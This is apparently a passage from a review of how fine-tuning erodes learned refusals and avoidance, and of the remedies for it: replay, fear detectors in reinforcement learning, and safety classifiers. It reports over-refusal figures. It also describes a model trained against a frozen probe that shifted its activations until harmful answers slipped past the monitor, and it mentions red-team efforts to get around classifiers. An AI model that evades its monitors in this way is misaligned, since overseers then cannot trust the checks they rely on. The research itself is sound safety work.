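Sensory preconditioning is the clearest example. An experimenter first presents two harmless cues together, such as a light and a tone, then later pairs only the tone with a shock. The animal may then fear the light too, although the light was never paired with a shock. Baczkowski and colleagues give an everyday version, in which someone often sees the neighbours buying dog food and infers that they own a dog. If that person has been bitten by a dog, meeting the neighbours becomes a sign that one may be nearby. Baczkowski and colleagues cite evidence that hippocampal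 replay can link such separate memories, which would let a brain learn about dangerous combinations of events that it has never experienced.

A frightening event also leaves a memory of its circumstances. Someone frightened by a dog at a picnic may remember the park, the picnic and the smell of the food that attracted the dog, any of which can later serve as a warning. People can also recognise a new threat by its similarity to an old one, or learn of it from others. Each of these lets a person think about the danger again without facing it, so people may rehearse the memory more often than the number of direct encounters suggests.

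Contradictory experiences may also weaken a frightening memory less than an ordinary one. In Baczkowski and colleagues' example, a person who was attacked by a dog in a park later meets a friendly dog on a lead with a familiar neighbour. As in the latent-cause explanation of extinction, the person treats the two events as separate situations, so meeting the friendly dog barely weakens the memory of the attack. This preserves what the person learned from the attack, but it can also leave someone afraid of dogs after years of meeting only friendly ones.

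## Replaying dangers during later training

The most direct way to keep a network from losing an old lesson is to keep training it on that lesson. A developer saves some of the old examples and mixes them into later training data, so the data still includes dangers the network no longer encounters. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) calls this idea rehearsal and traces it to a 1995 paper by Robins.

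This kind of replay solves the problem of rarity. The agent with 100 million stored transitions, described earlier, trained on a catastrophe about once every 15,600 batches. If a developer mixes 500 old examples with 5,000 new ones, an average batch of 16 contains one or two old examples. Deciding what the network should learn from them is harder.

### Stored answers and stored outputs

The plainest method, example replay, stores prompts with the right answers and adds a term for them to the loss:

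L = L_new + β · CE(stored answers).

L_new is the loss on the new task, and β sets how much the old examples count. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives each token of the stored answer, averaged over the tokens. It is zero only when the network gives every token a probability of 1.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, proposed storing the network's own earlier outputs instead. For each possible answer or next token, a network computes a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. Dark experience replay records these scores, *z*, and later penalises the network for departing from them:

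L = L_new + α · (current scores − z)²,

with the squared differences summed or averaged over all the scores. This is a form of distillation, and "output matching" is a plainer name for it. "Dark" refers to the information in the scores of answers that the network did not choose. For instance, a network's scores for a handwritten 2 may show that it looks a little like a 3, which the label "2" leaves out. Buzzega and colleagues tested the method on image recognition, where it usually preserved old learning better than replaying the labels did. They also proposed a combined version, which adds both terms to L_new.

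A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a model chooses between two opening words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. Their scores are 2 and 1, so the model refuses with a probability of e²/(e² + e), or 73%. Training on code then swaps the scores, and the probability falls to 27%. If the code training has no further effect, output matching only returns the scores to 2 and 1, while example replay pushes the probability past 73% towards 100%. If the two methods are combined, each with a weight of 1, and output matching averages the squared score differences over the two words, the probability settles at about 80%.

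Buzzega and colleagues fill their buffer by reservoir sampling, which gives every example in the stream the same chance of being stored. This method works for common lessons but will usually miss rare dangers. If one experience in 100,000 is dangerous, as it was for the trained Pong agent, a buffer of 500 would contain 0.005 dangerous experiences on average. Developers who want to preserve refusals therefore choose the stored examples deliberately.

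### What each kind of replay preserves

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared all three methods in the same experiment that produced the earlier results without replay. They took 500 examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal and 150 paired a harmless request with a helpful answer. They mixed all 500 into each task's 5,000 examples. For output matching, they used the original model's scores from before it was trained on any of the three tasks.

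The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused on the harder of the two benchmarks.

| Training | Mistral-7B: harmful compliance (%) | Mistral-7B: over-refusal (%) | Llama-3-8B: harmful compliance (%) | Llama-3-8B: over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
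| Example replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Output matching preserved each model's earlier behaviour, including its faults. Mistral had fulfilled about half of the harmful requests, and it still fulfilled nearly half. Llama had refused most of the harmless requests on the hard benchmark, and it still did. The method therefore prevented forgetting almost perfectly, but it does little for a developer who dislikes the original behaviour.

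Example replay, by contrast, made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, so the model must have learned new caution and not just retained what it had. It also became too cautious, refusing two thirds of the harmless requests. In the animal experiments, the closer parallel is further conditioning, not a lasting memory. Llama had little room to become more cautious on the hard benchmark, but on the easier one its over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%, compared with 4.5% under output matching and 10.5% under both methods together.

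Replay also made Mistral safer on harmful requests it used to fulfil, even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado had stored only requests that the original model already refused. A control run suggests that the replay terms produced these effects. It included the stored examples in the same batches but left them out of the loss, and the models then complied with harmful requests about as often as without replay, at 71.2% for Mistral and 41.7% for Llama.

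Two features of the experiment may have encouraged over-refusal. The program averaged the losses on old and new examples separately within each minibatch, so a single stored example counted as much as all the new ones in its minibatch. This gave the stored examples more influence than their 9% share of the data suggests. The harmful prompts were also direct requests, while the harmless ones imitated the elaborate wording people use to trick models. A model could have learned to refuse any plainly worded prompt that sounded alarming, and much of the over-refusal benchmarks consists of such prompts.

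The mix of refusals and helpful answers matters too. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral with 250 examples of each kind, in two task orders. In one order, over-refusal fell from 58.8% to 48.0%, while harmful compliance rose from 8.3% to 13.8%. In the other, over-refusal fell from 64.6% to 50.0%, while harmful compliance rose from 6.7% to 7.9%. That is a reasonable trade-off for many uses, but even 48.0% is almost four times the original over-refusal rate of 13%. The researchers did not vary the size of the buffer or try another source of examples.

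In Mistral, the combined method gave results much closer to example replay than to output matching, perhaps because of how the method averages errors. The example above averages the squared differences over two words, but a real model scores tens of thousands of tokens at each step. Raising the scores of a few refusal words adds very little to that average, so output matching does little to prevent it.

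Tests of the new tasks don't show any of this. Mistral's final coding score was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, and also without replay. A developer who checked only the coding score and harmful compliance would choose example replay and learn about the over-refusal from users.

### Refusals without the original representation

Output matching keeps behaviour close to the original, so a developer might hope to monitor safety by checking whether the model's internal representation of refusal has changed. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the numbers that a layer computes. Researchers find this direction by averaging those numbers over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones. When they remove it from the model's computations, the model stops refusing almost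 entirely.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how far this direction had turned, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. In Mistral, the score was 0.976 after output matching, 0.718 after example replay and 0.737 without replay. Although the last two scores are nearly the same, harmful compliance was 1.0% with example replay and 69.6% without replay. The score therefore measures how much the direction changed, but not whether the model became safer or more dangerous.

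They also removed the direction from the trained models. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching, about the same share as in the original model, but only 6% after example replay. Llama's refusals after example replay evidently depended on something else, perhaps another direction or another layer, which supports the view that example replay teaches a new way of refusing instead of protecting the old one. In Mistral the difference was smaller, with 32% eliminated after output matching and 19% after example replay.

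### How many examples, and which

A small buffer of stored examples can be enough. Alssum and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then on 5,000 mathematics problems. After the mathematics training, harmful compliance was 66.0% without replay and 0.5% with output matching on 250 stored examples. In a harder case, a tenth of the new data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers. Compliance was then 76.7% without replay, 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with only 50.

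Stored examples can also be used to check each update. A method called A-GEM computes one gradient for the new task and another for the stored examples. If their dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the update. In Alssum and colleagues' tests, A-GEM worked nearly as well as output matching on harmless data, but compliance rose to 16.6% on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples.

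Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that 50 examples helped much less. They fine-tuned a Llama model of the same size on 20,000 general instructions and added randomly chosen safety examples with their answers. With 50 safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 50.7% of a set of attack prompts. The rate was 14.4% with 250 and 7.1% with 1,000. Dilution is probably part of the reason 50 examples helped less, because 50 is 1% of 5,000 but only 0.25% of 20,000.

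They also found that refusals of harmful requests helped more than any other type of example, and that it helped to spread them evenly over categories of harm. With 150 examples chosen this way, 20.4% of answers were unsafe, compared with 27.4% when the examples were chosen at random. With 1,000 examples the advantage almost disappeared (6.3% against 7.1%), presumably because a large random sample covers most categories anyway. Adding more examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

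The wording of a stored refusal might also matter. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that half of Llama-3-8B's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". When they trained a model to give one fixed refusal, it learned the sentence within about 100 steps, as fast as it learned an unrelated sentence. They suspect that such refusals are easy to overwrite because they have so little connection with the request.

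To test this, they taught models either a fixed refusal or answers that explained what was wrong with each request, then fine-tuned them on harmless data. In three experiments with different models and data, the final rate of harmful answers was 16 to 19 percentage points lower with explanations. But much of this difference existed before the harmless fine-tuning began. During that fine-tuning, the rate rose by 63 points with fixed refusals and 60 with explanations in Mistral-7B, and by 26 and 30 points in Qwen2.5-7B. The explanations clearly lasted better only in the third experiment. All the models trained on explanations still ended up giving harmful answers to more than half of the requests, so good wording doesn't remove the need for continued replay.

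### Replay that the model writes itself

A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model usually can't replay the original safety examples, because developers seldom publish them. Even the original developer may have lost them or had to delete them to protect privacy. The model is then the best remaining record of what it learned. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) describes one way to use it, which is to show a model a few old or handwritten examples and have it write more of the same kind.

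Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, applied the idea to refusals. They had each model write requests related to safety and then answer them, and they mixed the results into later training as a tenth of the data. The difference between these examples and the original ones has two parts:

total difference = difference in requests + average difference in answers,

where each difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. Fang and colleagues argue that both parts are small, the second because safety training has already taught the model to answer as the original examples did.

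Their own results cast doubt on the second point. The table shows the average share of Llama-3-8B's answers that were harmful after training on each of five ordinary tasks.

| Safety examples mixed in | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.28 |
| Written by the model, unedited | 5.91 |
| Written by the model, unsafe answers removed | 4.99 |
| Written by the model, unsafe answers rewritten | 0.58 |
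| BeaverTails, a public collection | 31.60 |

Nearly all the benefit came from rewriting the models' unsafe answers, which typically made up less than a tenth of their output. This agrees with the comparison between output matching and example replay. A model trained on its own answers keeps its faults and improves only if someone supplies better answers. The public collection made the model much worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to noisy or poor examples.

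The original examples were available for only one of their models, OLMo-2-7B. Its rate of harmful answers was 0.95% without replay, 0.60% with the original examples and 0.50% with rewritten examples of its own. Replaying self-written examples therefore seems adequate when the originals are unavailable, although this model rarely gave harmful answers even without replay.

Some of the rewriting may have taught excessive caution. In one example, Llama generated a request for a vivid murder scene for a crime novel and then agreed to help. Many people would consider the request harmless, but Fang and colleagues treated the response as a failure. They measured harmful answers and accuracy on the tasks, but not how often the models refused harmless requests. Accuracy mostly changed by less than one point, though Mistral's fell by nine points on a test of working out what pronouns refer to.

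More replay sometimes made the model less safe. When Fang and colleagues trained Llama on mathematics and raised the share of examples the model had written itself from 10% to 30%, harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suggest that a large volume of artificial data adds noise. The developer also has to collect the examples before the new training starts, because a model that has lost its refusals can no longer write good examples of them.

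### Replaying catastrophes in reinforcement learning

Replay has worked less well with agents that learn from rewards. Drawing catastrophes from the buffer more often did not help the agents that Lipton and colleagues trained. They reported this in a single sentence without figures, so it is weak evidence, but there is a plausible reason for it.

The record of a fall covers only the last step. Lipton and colleagues noticed that in Cart-Pole, the agent can no longer save the pole five moves before it drops, so it needs low estimates for states well before that. In Q-learning, low estimates spread backwards one step at a time, and only when the agent also trains on the steps in between. A state's estimate also depends on the best action available next, so it stays high until every way forward looks bad. Replaying the final step repeatedly does not speed this up. Lipton and colleagues concluded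 that the agent has to learn about a zone of danger around the catastrophe.

Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, compared agents with mice. Eight thirsty mice crossed a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water, while a robot hunted them and blew air at them when it got close. The agents faced a simulated version of the task, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff of air. They used TD-MPC2, which learns to predict the results of its actions and plans a few steps ahead.

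The mice reached the water without capture 86% of the time and the agents about 80%. About 70% of the mice's paths followed the walls, and the mice often waited near the entrance when they couldn't see the robot, while the agents went more or less straight to the goal and never waited. The mice began avoiding the robot after a single puff, but the agents needed several.

Han and colleagues first tried prioritized replay, which trains more often on experiences that the agent predicted poorly. The agents learned faster but behaved much as before. They then built what they call a trauma-inspired buffer, which fills a fixed share of each training batch with bad experiences and multiplies the penalties in them by 200. In short tests of 5,000 steps, a share of 50% worked best, but the longer experiments relied mainly on the larger penalties.

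Both changes distort what happened, so the buffer changes what the agent is trying to achieve as well as what it remembers. Suppose a route leads to the goal 99 times in 100 and to a puff of air once. Its true average reward is 0.98, but if half the training examples are puffs, the agent's estimate falls to zero. The larger penalty has an even stronger effect. An agent that gets nothing for staying put should set out if its chance of capture is below 50%, but with a penalty of 200, it should do so only if the chance is below about 0.5%.

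With this buffer, the agents took more varied paths and stayed closer to the walls, but they still didn't wait at the entrance. To get waiting, Han and colleagues also had to change the target that the agent learns from:

target = r + γ · (Q(s′, a′) − α · Var Q(s′, ·)),

where *a′* is the action the agent would take next, and Var is how much the estimates for different actions in the new state vary. They vary most when the predator is near, because some moves are then much worse than others. The extra term makes such states less attractive.

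| | Mice | Ordinary agent | Agent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with waiting at the start (%) | 27.7 | 0 | 32.4 |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Overlap with places mice visited (%) | – | 20.9 | 86.1 |

The 86.1% overlap is less impressive than it looks because it reflects only whether mice and agents ever visited the same places, not how often. Han and colleagues also pooled the runs of two agents trained with different values of α, which probably widened the area covered. The improved agents still used the middle of the arena more than mice do. Training was unstable, and caution appeared only with certain settings.

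The study is also only indirect evidence about forgetting, because Han and colleagues compared the habits of trained agents with those of mice and did not test whether the agents would keep avoiding the predator through later training. A large penalty alone is unlikely to make them do so, since the Pong agent kept entering its forbidden region despite a penalty larger than any possible score.

### Outdated and unrecorded dangers

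Replayed examples keep training the network to avoid a hazard even after it has disappeared, or to refuse requests that a developer has since decided to allow. The network is then like the dog that keeps jumping after the shocks have stopped, except that ordinary safe experience can't correct it while the replay continues. Someone has to notice the change and delete the stored examples.

How quickly a record goes out of date depends on what it contains. A stored transition describes an event, and a Q-learning program recalculates its target each time it replays one, so the record stays useful as long as the world works the same way. Stored scores are the network's outputs at the time they were saved. Buzzega and colleagues warn that after a sudden change in the data, a buffer may contain scores heavily biased by earlier tasks. They added the right answers to the combined method partly to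 correct for this.

The opposite problem is a danger that nobody recorded, though refusals do generalise to some extent. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested their models on three further collections of harmful requests, and after example replay Mistral fulfilled at most 2% of the requests in any of them. But those collections cover much the same sorts of harm as the stored examples. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports a stricter test of a different method, which uses a model trained on harmful examples to choose which tokens of new data to train on. The researchers left privacy violations out of those harmful examples, then put some into the new data, and the method still preserved safety much better than ordinary fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but the method filters new data rather than replaying stored examples.

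An agent that learns only from its own experience has no such head start. It can't replay a fall it has never had, and if its first fall is fatal, it gets no later training. Han and colleagues' mice waited at the entrance before they had seen the robot on that run. The researchers attribute some of the mice's caution to evolution, which has no equivalent in a replay buffer that starts out empty.

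## Separate danger detectors that keep their own memory

Replay protects earlier learning within the main network. Another approach trains a separate detector network only to tell dangerous situations from safe ones, and its output serves as a warning to the main network. The two networks share no weights, so ordinary training on the task can't overwrite the detector.

Researchers who build such detectors often compare them to the amygdala. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety system in which the amygdala rates how threatening something is and the frontal lobe can then damp the fear. The comparison has some merit, because a very old fear depended on the amygdala in the rats described earlier. Those with amygdala damage froze far less to a tone they had learned to fear sixteen months before.

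But later learning does change the amygdala, as the earlier experiments on extinction and on recalled memories suggest. Separation doesn't fully protect an artificial detector either. The detector learns by gradient descent, so it would forget dangers like any other network if examples of them disappeared from its training. Its main protection is a permanent store of examples, which is closer to a replay buffer than to anything known in the amygdala.

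### The intrinsic-fear algorithm

Lipton and colleagues developed the best-known version, called intrinsic fear, between 2016 and 2018. They added a second network, the fear model, to a standard DQN. It takes a state *s* and returns a number F(*s*) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. That number of steps is the fear radius, *k*. On each turn, the program does the following:

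1. The agent acts, usually choosing the action with the highest estimate, and the program stores the transition in the ordinary replay buffer.
2. If the step ended in a catastrophe, the program copies the last *k* states into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. If the episode was shorter than *k*, all of it counts as danger.
3. The program draws a batch from the ordinary buffer and trains the Q-network on it, using an altered target.
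4. It draws a second batch, half from the danger buffer with the label 1 and half from the safe buffer with the label 0, and trains the fear model on that.

The altered target is

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′),

where λ is the fear factor, which sets how much fear counts against reward. (Lipton and colleagues write the formula without γ, which amounts to setting it to 1.) If the new state is itself a catastrophe, the target is just r − λ. The program raises λ gradually from zero at the start of training, because large values otherwise made training unstable.

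The equal halves in step 4 solve the problem of rarity by making danger states half of every batch. The agent described earlier had 200 catastrophes among 100 million transitions. With a fear radius of 5, its danger buffer holds about 1,000 states, and every batch of 32 contains 16 of them. Catastrophes are rare enough that the program never has to delete any of these states.

The Q-network can still forget, and its estimates may drift until the agent heads for the cliff again. But the agent now receives a penalty on its first steps into the danger zone, so it can turn back and relearn to avoid the cliff without falling.

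Equal halves also mean that F isn't really a probability. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 states in the danger buffer come from one bend in a road, and that the safe buffer holds a million states. After 100,000 safe visits, the bend would make up a tenth of each buffer. A fear model that fitted both buffers perfectly would still give the bend a score of 50%, even though only about one visit in 1,000 had been dangerous. Fear of this kind does extinguish, but extremely slowly, and only if the agent keeps going back.

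### How much reward fear can cost

A fear penalty could make an agent avoid too much to do its job, but Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward it would lose. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy without the penalty spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. Then the best policy under the penalty earns, on average, at most λε less reward per step than that policy.

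Under the altered reward, the original best policy is penalized by at most λ for each step in danger and nothing elsewhere, so it loses at most λε. The fear-trained policy is the best policy for the altered reward, so it does at least as well under that reward. Its true reward is at least as high as its altered reward, because the fear penalty can only lower the reward. Its true reward is therefore at most λε below the best possible.

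With a fear factor of 0.5 and a best policy that spends 1% of its time in danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step, so an agent that could have earned 0.8 earns at least 0.795. With a fear factor of 40, the value Lipton and colleagues used on the hill, the loss could be as much as 0.4, half of what the agent could have earned. If the best policy spends 2.5% of its time in danger at that same fear factor, the bound reaches 1, the whole range of reward, and so guarantees nothing.

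False alarms loosen the bound too. If the fear model wrongly reports danger on a fraction *f* of the best policy's steps, the loss can be up to λ(ε + *f*), by the same argument. Lipton and colleagues' second theorem covers errors in the fear model and gives a bound on the loss that is inversely proportional to the number of training examples. But the constant in the proof is 3,200. Even with a fear factor of 0.5 and a fairly inflexible network whose VC dimension (a standard measure of flexibility) is 1,000, the bound isn't useful until the model has been trained on more than 1.6 million examples.

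Both theorems concern the best policy for the altered reward. Neither shows that training will find that policy.

### Results in five environments

On the hill, Lipton and colleagues used a fear radius of 5. Each step there earned at most 1, so with a fear factor of 40, a fear score of 0.3 cancelled the reward from at least 12 steps. Every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs, while the ordinary DQN kept returning to the edge.

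In Cart-Pole, the results depended heavily on the fear radius. With a short radius, some agents survived for millions of steps and others failed repeatedly. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only in the last five moves before a failure, which was too late to prevent it. In the better runs, the model often gave scores between 0.1 and 0.5 well before that, so the agent could distinguish mild danger from certain disaster. Lipton and colleagues then set the radius to 20, and the agents with a fear model did far better than those without.

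They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5.

| Game | Reward with fear model | Catastrophes with fear model |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest (shooting fish under water) | Higher | About the same |
| Asteroids (shooting rocks from a ship) | Higher | Fewer |
| Freeway (crossing a busy road) | Learned the game, while the ordinary agent never scored | Not the main difference |

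The Seaquest result is hard to interpret. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a way of playing in which losing lives was worth the extra points, which is always possible when the penalty is finite. The Freeway result is striking but provides little evidence about forgetting, because an agent that has never scored has nothing to forget. The fear model probably helped there by guiding the agent's early learning. The evidence that a fear model breaks the cycle of forgetting comes mainly from the hill and Cart-Pole, which are very simple environments.

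### Learning fear from examples

The fear model needs examples of catastrophes, as a replay buffer does. Sanchez and colleagues tried to avoid this need by training the detector beforehand, much as people and some animals learn about dangers from their parents. Their agent walked along a simulated sidewalk towards a goal, and stepping into the street ended the episode without a penalty. Before the agent started, they trained a memory module on 38 three-step sequences that led towards the street and 38 that didn't.

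The module compares the agent's last three views with those it has stored. If the match with the dangerous sequences exceeds a threshold, the module reduces the agent's reward. A low threshold therefore makes the agent fearful. The table gives averages over five training runs of 1,000 episodes, with each episode limited to 150 steps.

| Agent | Average steps per episode |
|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 |
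| Fear of single images | 60.8 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 |

With low and medium thresholds, the agents survived somewhat longer than without fear, but this was of little use because they almost never reached the goal. Their average reward was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for a method that starts from a known good policy. The ordinary agent also failed, so fear can't be the only cause.

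The agent whose fear signal was based on single images did worst. It received a penalty of about half a point on nearly every step, whatever it did, until the episode ended. Walking into the street was the quickest way to end the episode, which shows that a badly designed fear signal can encourage the catastrophe.

### Fear in driving systems

Two driving systems from 2026 use fear to decide who or what should be in control. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, trained several networks to predict what will happen next and how likely a safety violation is. Their fear signal is

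fear = β · predicted harm + (1 − β) · uncertainty,

where β lies between 0 and 1. If fear passes a threshold, an expert takes over for a short time, and the agent later imitates what the expert did. The threshold drops when recent predictions have been poor, so the expert steps in sooner in unfamiliar surroundings.

In 100 test scenarios based on recorded traffic and deliberately made more dangerous, the system collided in 13.2% of cases. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent collided in 43.8%, and an earlier fear-based system in 29.0%. Hu and colleagues also ran a small wheeled robot through four indoor courses, 20 times each. The robot succeeded in all 80 runs with the system and in 47 with the ordinary agent.

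The expert's corrections probably account for much of the success. Two other methods that learn from human corrections, but have no fear signal, succeeded in 70 and 67 of the 80 robot trials. The uncertainty term averages how much variation each network expects, so it can be low even when all the networks are wrong about something new. How much the networks disagree with one another would be a better sign that a situation is unfamiliar. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be badly calibrated when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual.

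The predicting networks in their system learn from the agent's own experience without a separate store of dangers, so their memory isn't protected as it is in Lipton and colleagues' system. When the researchers moved the agent to a new route, its performance fell less than that of the other methods and recovered faster. The experiment ended on the second route, so it tested how well the agent adapted but not what it remembered of the first. The system also penalizes fear, with a penalty that shrinks whenever average fear is below a target, which could in principle produce the same cycle as the shrinking penalties described earlier.

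*Brain-SAD* (Rong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) calculates fear in nearly the same way, from imagined continuations of the current scene, but uses it to choose between two policies. When fear is low, a long-term policy weighs reward against expected fear. When fear is high, a short-term policy limits steering and acceleration to a range that depends on how hard the car must brake to avoid its neighbours. The design imitates a pathway from the amygdala to the prefrontal cortex, with "nervousness" and "calmness" signals named after norepinephrine and serotonin. The match to biology is loose, because most of the brain's norepinephrine and serotonin comes from cells in the brainstem.

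In Rong and colleagues' hardest single-intersection test, the car got through 97.1% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the earlier fear-based system and 96.7% for the best rival. Fear's separate contribution was small. In a simpler scene, success fell from 97.6% to 96.0% when they removed the imagined continuations, a difference of two or three episodes in 150. The car also drove closer to other vehicles than most of its rivals did. In that simpler scene, its median time to a possible collision was 1.0 seconds, against 1.7 for the most cautious system. Traffic was present throughout training, so these results don't show whether the avoidance would survive a long period without danger.

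### Classifiers that guard language models

The counterpart for language models is a classifier that screens requests and answers. Its weights are separate from the main model's, so fine-tuning the main model on code or German summaries doesn't change the classifier.

A request and its answer can need different verdicts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a classifier for answers, gives the example of a request for arson techniques. The request is harmful, but the answer may be harmless, such as a refusal or an explanation of how investigators study fires. A harmless request can also lead to a harmful answer if the model gives too much information that the user didn't ask for.

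Researchers at Anthropic describe their own system, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Their previous version used one classifier for requests and another that read only the answers. They replaced both with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This took about 50% more compute, so they added a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier.

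In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned language model. The researchers paid people to look for ways around the systems and counted a serious failure when one method got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

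| System | Computing cost (previous version = 100) | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036 |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050 |

The failure rates are based on 13, 2, 5 and 1 successful methods, so the order of the last three could easily be due to chance. The fall in compute is much clearer. The final system also held up well, since about 1,700 hours of attempts produced no method that worked on all eight questions.

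### Blind spots, forgetting and false alarms

A detector that never changes can't learn about new dangers. Sanchez and colleagues' module recognises only situations that resemble its 38 examples, and a classifier for weapons of mass destruction would presumably let through a request for help with fraud.

A frozen detector can also fail on dangers it already covers if it reads the main model's internal numbers and those numbers change. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured this in 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained probes on the original models to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In 84 of the fine-tuned versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least ten percentage points.

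The probe's accuracy depended on which token it read. At the last token of the request, it missed at most 3% of harmful requests in any version, even one that complied with 91.7% of them. At the end of the template, just before the answer begins, it missed a median of 39% in the versions that had become less safe. So the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests after they had largely stopped acting on it, which is good evidence that fine-tuning had hidden the basis for refusal instead of erasing it. This suggests that developers should place a probe at the request. They may still need to recheck it, because *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that frozen monitors lose accuracy after fine-tuning. They lose much less after quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision.

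Training a model to satisfy a detector creates a different problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a language model trained to lower a frozen probe's score. The model's internal activations shifted until harmful answers fell on the safe side of the probe's boundary, though a newly trained probe could still tell harmful answers from safe ones. A fear penalty carries the same risk, because the agent gains from a lower fear score whether or not the danger is lower. Lipton and colleagues' fear model is partly protected, unlike a frozen module, because it trains on each new catastrophe.

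Retraining the detector helps only if the old dangers stay in its training data, because a network devoted to safety can evidently forget as badly as a general one. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless general instructions. One of them, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 85% of harmful prompts to refusing none, because its answers had become too incoherent to count as either refusal or compliance. Another, WildGuard, fell from 35% to 5%. The test had only 20 prompts, and nobody would update a classifier this way if they still needed it to classify, but a drop from 17 refusals to none is unlikely to be chance.

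False alarms matter more as dangers become rarer. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' table refused one request in 2,000. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught it, it would also refuse about 49 harmless ones. That trade-off is probably acceptable for weapons of mass destruction. A developer who ran a separate classifier for each of many lesser harms would turn away far more people for less benefit.

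Removing the detector has different effects in the two settings. The fear penalty shapes the Q-network during training, so an agent that has finished learning can keep its avoidance without the fear model. If the agent continues training without the fear model, its avoidance can decay again. A classifier that screens answers doesn't change the main model's weights, and anyone who has those weights can run the main model without the classifier. The main model then refuses only what it was trained to refuse, and later fine-tuning can weaken those refusals.

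## Limiting how far later training can move the weights

Later training damages an old lesson by moving weights that the lesson depends on, so developers can try to limit that movement. Some methods penalise changes to important weights, and others hold the network's activations steady or remove part of each update. These methods look most useful to developers who can't keep training on old examples, although most still need some examples of the old behaviour.

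### Penalising changes to important weights

The simplest restriction pulls every weight equally towards its original value, as Luo and colleagues did with their invented language. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, pulls harder on the weights that matter more. Its loss is

L = L_new + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after the original training, Fᵢ is the weight's importance, and λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

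The importance Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information. To estimate it, the program runs the original model on old examples, calculates how fast the log-probability of each answer changes as the weight changes, and averages the squares of these rates. If Fᵢ is high, a small change in the weight would change the model's answers a lot. Springer and colleagues use the full version, a matrix F with an entry for every pair of weights. For a small change Δθ, the divergence between the old and new answers is about ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ. EWC keeps only the diagonal, because the full matrix for a model with 7 billion weights has about 49 quintillion entries.

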